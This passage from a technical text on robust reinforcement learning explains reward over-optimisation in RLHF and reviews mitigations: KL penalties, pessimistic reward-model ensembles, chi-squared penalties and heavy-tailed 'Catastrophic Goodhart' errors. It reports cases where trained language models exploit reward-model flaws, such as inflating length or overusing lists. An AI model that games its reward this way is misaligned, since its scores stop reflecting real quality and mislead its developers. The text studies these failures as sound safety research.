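At a radius of 1, the opponent can make either action end in a fall. The learner therefore sprints, which has a penalty of 1, rather than crawls, which has a penalty of 20, even though crawling is safe under both types of conditions. The larger radius makes the estimate more cautious but leads the learner to choose the riskier action. Ganguly and Křetínský require a radius of at most 1, but the learner already switches to sprinting at about 0.983.

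A designer who looks only at the guaranteed value can easily miss the problem, because that value falls steadily as the radius grows. The gap between the actions' worst-case values is a more useful sign. Once nearly every action has a worst-case value about equal to that of the worst state, the ambiguity set no longer helps the learner choose.

### Changes that the set leaves out

A wide set can also omit the change that matters. Suppose the learner has narrowed B's range to 0.65–0.75, and B's true value then drops to 0.3. The worst-case rule still chooses B, as an ordinary learner would, and earns 0.35 less than the guaranteed 0.65.

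A common example is a disaster that is absent from the data. A disaster with a probability of 1% has a 68% chance of not appearing in 38 observations, and if it doesn't appear, a KL ball around the observed frequencies excludes it at any radius. Total variation and Wasserstein sets can include it, but only if the designer lists it as a possible next state, so they also exclude failures that nobody has thought of.

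### Warning signs

Designers can look for most of these problems before they deploy a policy.

| Sign in the task | Estimate at risk | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions are safe, and mistakes are hard to undo | Soft value | Train a second critic without entropy and compare how the two rank actions |
| Actions have similar averages but very different worst outcomes | Soft value | Measure the average of the worst 5% of test runs |
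| The learner must try an action to learn about it | Worst case | Count how often it tries actions with wide ranges |
| Worst-case values are nearly the same for all actions | Worst case | Shrink the set and see whether the preferred action changes |
| The data contain no failures, or conditions may change in new ways | Worst case | Test changes that the set excludes |

Switching to the other estimate does not always change the decision. In Zhang and colleagues' first example, suppose the ambiguity set allows a safe action in the good state to fail with probability x. The good state's worst-case value is then 1 − 21x, which is below −1 when x exceeds about 9.5%, so a worst-case learner would choose the hopeless state too. That is the right choice if failures really are so common, but at τ = 1 the hopeless state has the higher soft value even if a safe action never fails.

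## Rewards learned from human judgements

Developers often train language models to give the answers that people prefer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x,y), and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

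P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(x,y′) − r(x,y) ) ).

A gap of 1 between two scores predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers.

The language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the short pieces of text it adds one at a time. The transitions are certain, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. Only the reward is ambiguous, and a fixed penalty on the policy can be exactly equivalent to taking the worst case over rewards.

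Training favours answers whose scores overstate their quality, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. The problem gets worse as training continues, because new answers become less like those people judged. The score keeps rising while the true quality first improves and then declines. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

### The KL penalty

The standard protection is to penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before this stage of training:

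max over π of E( r(x,y) ) − β D(π‖π_ref).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers use the penalty because a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. They often apply the penalty at each token and add the score at the end of the answer.

The best policy has the same form as the soft policy with a prior, where β is the temperature:

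π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z.

The penalty limits the effect of errors without removing it. If the reward model scores an answer too high by e, the answer's weight in this formula grows by a factor of exp(e/β). For an error of 1, the factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the exact resulting loss in true reward and find that it grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β.

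The reward duality shows which errors the penalty guards against. The opponent may reduce rewards by x(y) as long as the average of exp(x(y)/β) under the reference model is at most 1. It therefore cannot lower the reward of any answer y by more than β log(1/π_ref(y)), however much it raises the others. At β = 1, this limit is 6.9 for an answer that the reference model gives 0.1% of the time and 0.2 for one it gives 80% of the time. The protection is strongest for rare answers, which is sensible if people mostly judged common ones.

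### One prompt and three reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose three models score two answers as follows.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The mean score is 2.10 for A and 1.97 for B, so A ranks first by the mean. The lowest score is 0.2 for A and 1.9 for B, so B ranks first by the minimum. A third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. The variance is 1.81 for A and 0.002 for B, so B ranks first under this rule whenever λ is above 0.074.

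With the mean scores and β = 1, the KL penalty gives A a probability of

0.2e^2.10 / ( 0.2e^2.10 + 0.8e^1.97 ), or about 0.22.

The result would be the same if all three models had given 2.10 and 1.97. Model 3's score for A is 1.9 below the mean, which is more than log 5, or 1.61, the largest reduction that the KL penalty covers for this answer.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the mean, the minimum and the variance rule. They let an opponent change the weights on the reward models at a KL price, which leads to a formula that robust control already uses for uncertain next states:

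−β log of the average of exp(−rᵢ/β) over the models i.

As before, the estimate moves from the minimum towards the mean as β rises, and for large β it is about the mean minus variance/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the KL penalty weight for simplicity, but the two control different things and need not be equal.

| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Probability of A after adding a KL penalty with β = 1 |
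|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.10 | 1.97 | 22% |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.20 | 1.97 | 10% |
| Opponent with a KL price, β = 1 | 1.19 | 1.97 | 10% |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 1.90 | 4% |

Whether the cautious choice, B, is better depends on which models are right. Choosing A loses 1.7 if Model 3 is right, while choosing B loses about 1.1 if Models 1 and 2 are right. B is better on average unless Models 1 and 2 have more than a 62% chance of being right. Using the mean amounts to setting that chance at two thirds.

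Unlike the minimum, the variance rule penalises a surprisingly high score as much as a surprisingly low one. If Model 3 gave A a score of 6.0, every model would rank A first, but with λ = 2 the rule would still choose B. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71% with five models. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because the other terms are even harder to estimate. Their paper is theoretical and does not test any of the rules.

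Both pessimistic rules also need scores on a common scale. Human choices determine only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so Model 3 would fit the choices equally well if 2 were added to both its scores. The mean would still rank A first by the same margin, but the minimum and the variance rule with λ = 0.5 would switch from B to A. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term in training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

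### Recent tests of pessimistic rewards

The most direct recent comparison comes from Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on one reward model and judged its answers with a separate, larger one, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of pairs. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The table shows each method's improvement over the starting model at its best point in training, averaged over five seeds.

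| Method | Held-out score | Training score | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble mean with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

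The worst-case value performed worst of these, although its policy moved about as far from the starting model as the best method's did. Its ambiguity set allows the scores of the answers to one prompt to change by a total of δ. In the worst case, the most likely answer's score falls by the full δ, so the worst-case value is the expected score minus δ times that answer's probability. The learner can reduce this penalty only by spreading its choices more evenly.

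Minimax regret compares the policy with the best one under the same changed scores, so it tends to spread probability less. Suppose three answers score 2, 1 and 0, and δ = 2. The policy with the best worst case gives the first two answers equal probability, while the policy with the smallest maximum regret gives them 75% and 25%. If the scores are right, the first policy has an expected score of 1.5 and the second 1.75.

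Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much reward as the worst-case policy whenever the reward model ranks the answers correctly. Under that condition, though, a learner that always chose the top-scoring answer would do even better. The experiment is stronger evidence because its reward model did make ranking errors.

However, the experiment does not show that pessimism beats a KL penalty, because none of the methods included an explicit KL penalty. The simple regret method also did worse than plain GRPO. The full version increases δ as the policy moves away from the reference model, so it uses KL divergence to measure uncertainty. Wang and colleagues chose the full version's settings by a grid search. The figures also apply only if the developer stops training at the best moment, which requires a trustworthy held-out judge.

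#### Leaving out the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested whether a pessimistic reward can replace the penalty. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. First, it draws several answers from a base model and picks the one the reward model scores highest. Then it adjusts the reward model to score the picked answers lower relative to those of a reference policy, while keeping its predictions of the human choices accurate. This requirement stops the scores from falling arbitrarily far.

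On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, summaries selected with an ordinary reward model beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those selected with the pessimistic model. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward using PPO with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data and still performed well, so a large KL divergence is not always a sign of over-optimisation.

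Their guarantee covers only policies whose answers the dataset represents well. Drawing answers from the base model also limits how far the selected answers can diverge from that model, so a weaker form of the KL restriction remains. With n draws, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

#### Caution about individual answers

A uniform penalty can be too cautious about reliable scores and not cautious enough about unreliable ones. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust each answer separately. In GRPO and similar methods, training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the average for the prompt and less likely if it is below. They calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the answer to the other side of the average:

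Δ = |score − average score| / ‖features − average features‖.

The features are the numbers that the final layer combines into a score. Training then multiplies the answer's usual update by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error the designer wants to guard against. An answer with Δ = 2ε gets half its usual update, and one with Δ below ε gets an update in the opposite direction.

The method needs only one reward model. In tests on summarisation and instruction-following, it had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of a variance-penalised ensemble and two other methods for preventing over-optimisation. Because it considers only changes to the final layer, it cannot detect a fault in the features.

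These comparisons also depend on how well each algorithm optimises. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest score that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence and found that PPO and GRPO fell well short of it on two tasks. Best-of-n sampling, which draws many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close but needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt at the largest divergences. A method can therefore look better at a given divergence because it optimises more efficiently, even if its reward is no more reliable.

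### The first ensemble experiments

Interest in pessimistic ensembles for language models grew after Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance rule in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used an artificial test that Leo Gao and colleagues had introduced, in which a "gold" reward model takes the place of human judges. The gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

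Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the mean, minimum and variance rules all improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Of the three, only the mean showed over-optimisation, when the labels were noisy.

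With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and this clearly lowered performance.

The gold model provided both the training labels and the final scores, so the small reward models were trained on the same standard used to evaluate the policy. Human preferences may be harder to learn. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, both ensembles did worse than PPO with a single reward model, so the benefit does not appear in every set-up.

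Coste and colleagues say the extra training takes relatively little computation because every ensemble member starts from the same pretrained model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) treats the extra memory and computation as a burden and seeks an uncertainty estimate that needs only one reward model.

### Extreme scores at a low KL cost

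A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally gives enormous scores to bad answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. With such errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, even though their answers are no better than the reference model's.

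For example, suppose that the reference model gives answers that score above s with probability 1/s², and that these high scores are errors. A new policy gives such answers with probability 10/s and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is 0.08 for s = 1,000 and 0.00015 for s = 1,000,000, so the penalty shrinks as the errors get more extreme. If the reference model's probability were exp(−s) instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

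An ensemble makes such errors rarer but doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If three reward models have independent errors of this kind, all three scores exceed s with probability 1/s⁶. Their minimum therefore still has heavy-tailed errors, and for s = 1,000,000 the same policy change has a KL divergence of only 0.0007. Capping the score would rule out these policies.

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty works when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, if true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, lowering β far enough makes the average quality arbitrarily high. They add that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

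They also tested two open reward models. On 16,000 answers from an ordinary chat model, one reward model's scores were roughly normally distributed, with light tails. A search for texts with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting, because producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Heavy-tailed error therefore looks more like a possible future problem than an explanation for the over-optimisation researchers already see. Even where the errors are heavy-tailed, training may not find the harmful policies.

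### A chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak even for ordinary errors. Suppose that the reward model is accurate on average for the reference model's answers. Its average error under a new policy π is the reference model's average of (π/π_ref) × error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

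√( 1 + χ² ) × √( average squared error under π_ref ),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref. The χ² divergence therefore measures directly how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. It also grows much faster than KL for rare answers. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the χ² divergence is 999.

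One method penalises half the χ² divergence plus the KL divergence. Under a KL penalty alone, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards and β is the penalty's weight. Adding the χ² term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit falls from about 485 million to about 21.

One of their examples has four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which. The fourth answer is worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare answer, so the learner has to guess. The table shows the resulting policies when it guesses wrong.

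| Penalty | β | Probability of the safe answer | Probability of the worthless rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% |
| KL | 0.15 | 94% | 3% |
| χ² and KL | 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% |

The KL penalty largely works here with a larger β, but Huang and colleagues build a harder example in which no value of β works well. They also prove that, with the mixed penalty, the learner's shortfall relative to any other policy π* is at most of order √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 plus the χ² divergence of π* from the reference model. In the four-answer example, C is 2 for the safe answer and 2,000 for either rare one. The learner can therefore compete with policies that the data cover well, but the bound is weak for other policies.

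The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that the designer does not know. Without any such penalty, Xu and colleagues' policies generally did as well as this method or better on the summary dataset. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also uses a χ² penalty, but applies it to how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, rather than to its choices within each state.

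The χ² penalty still ignores disagreement between reward models. In the example with Answers A and B, the mixed penalty at β = 1 gives A a probability of 21%, almost the same as with the KL penalty.

### Errors that neither device catches

An ensemble can reveal an error only if at least one member avoids it. Eisenstein and colleagues studied how often all members share an error, using preferences from people instead of a gold model. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretrained networks, with five random seeds per network. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores for a trained policy's answers differed, especially between models from different pretrained networks.

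Ensembles of reward models built from different pretrained networks worked best. In best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, the outputs they selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built from a single pretrained network and 85.3% for single reward models. Taking the minimum reward across an ensemble generally worked less well than the other ways of combining rewards, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. These results support pessimism less than Coste and colleagues' results do.

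Some errors appeared in every ensemble member. In an assistant trained to be helpful, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the reward models gave high scores to the same feature, so neither the minimum nor the variance of their scores revealed the error.

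Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theory explains this limit. As an ensemble grows, training on its mean leads to the policy that is best for the average reward model, and the error from using only n models shrinks as 1/√n. If the average reward model is biased, adding more models of the same kind only brings the policy closer to the one that is best for that biased model.

The KL penalty can limit the effect of some shared errors, but only when the overrated answer is rare under the reference model. The table uses Answers A and B again, with assumed true values of 0.2 for A and about 2 for B. In the rows where all three models overrate A, Model 3 gives it 3.0. The probabilities again use β = 1.

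| Reference probability of A | Models that overrate A | Mean with KL penalty | Minimum alone | Minimum with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Two | 0.1% | 0% | 0.02% |
| 80% | Two | 82% | 0% | 42% |
| 0.1% | All three | 0.3% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 80% | All three | 92% | 100% | 92% |

The KL penalty keeps a bad answer rare if the reference model rarely gives it, whether or not the reward models agree. Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores avoids even a common bad answer, as long as one of the models gives it a low score. Neither method helps when the reference model often gives a bad answer and every reward model scores it too highly.

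Using both the minimum score and the KL penalty is not always safer than using one of them. When A is common and Model 3 detects its fault, a policy based on the minimum alone never chooses A. Adding the KL penalty makes the policy choose A 42% of the time, because the penalty pulls it towards the reference model's behaviour. A designer who distrusts that behaviour should therefore use a smaller β with a pessimistic score.

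Correcting a fault that every reward model shares takes new information. Huang and colleagues note that collecting fresh feedback during training, from people or from another AI system, can reduce over-optimisation because the reward model learns from the current policy's answers. They also note that such feedback is costly and impractical in many settings. New feedback helps only if the judges notice the fault. If people also prefer longer summaries for no good reason, their new choices will teach the reward model the same mistake.
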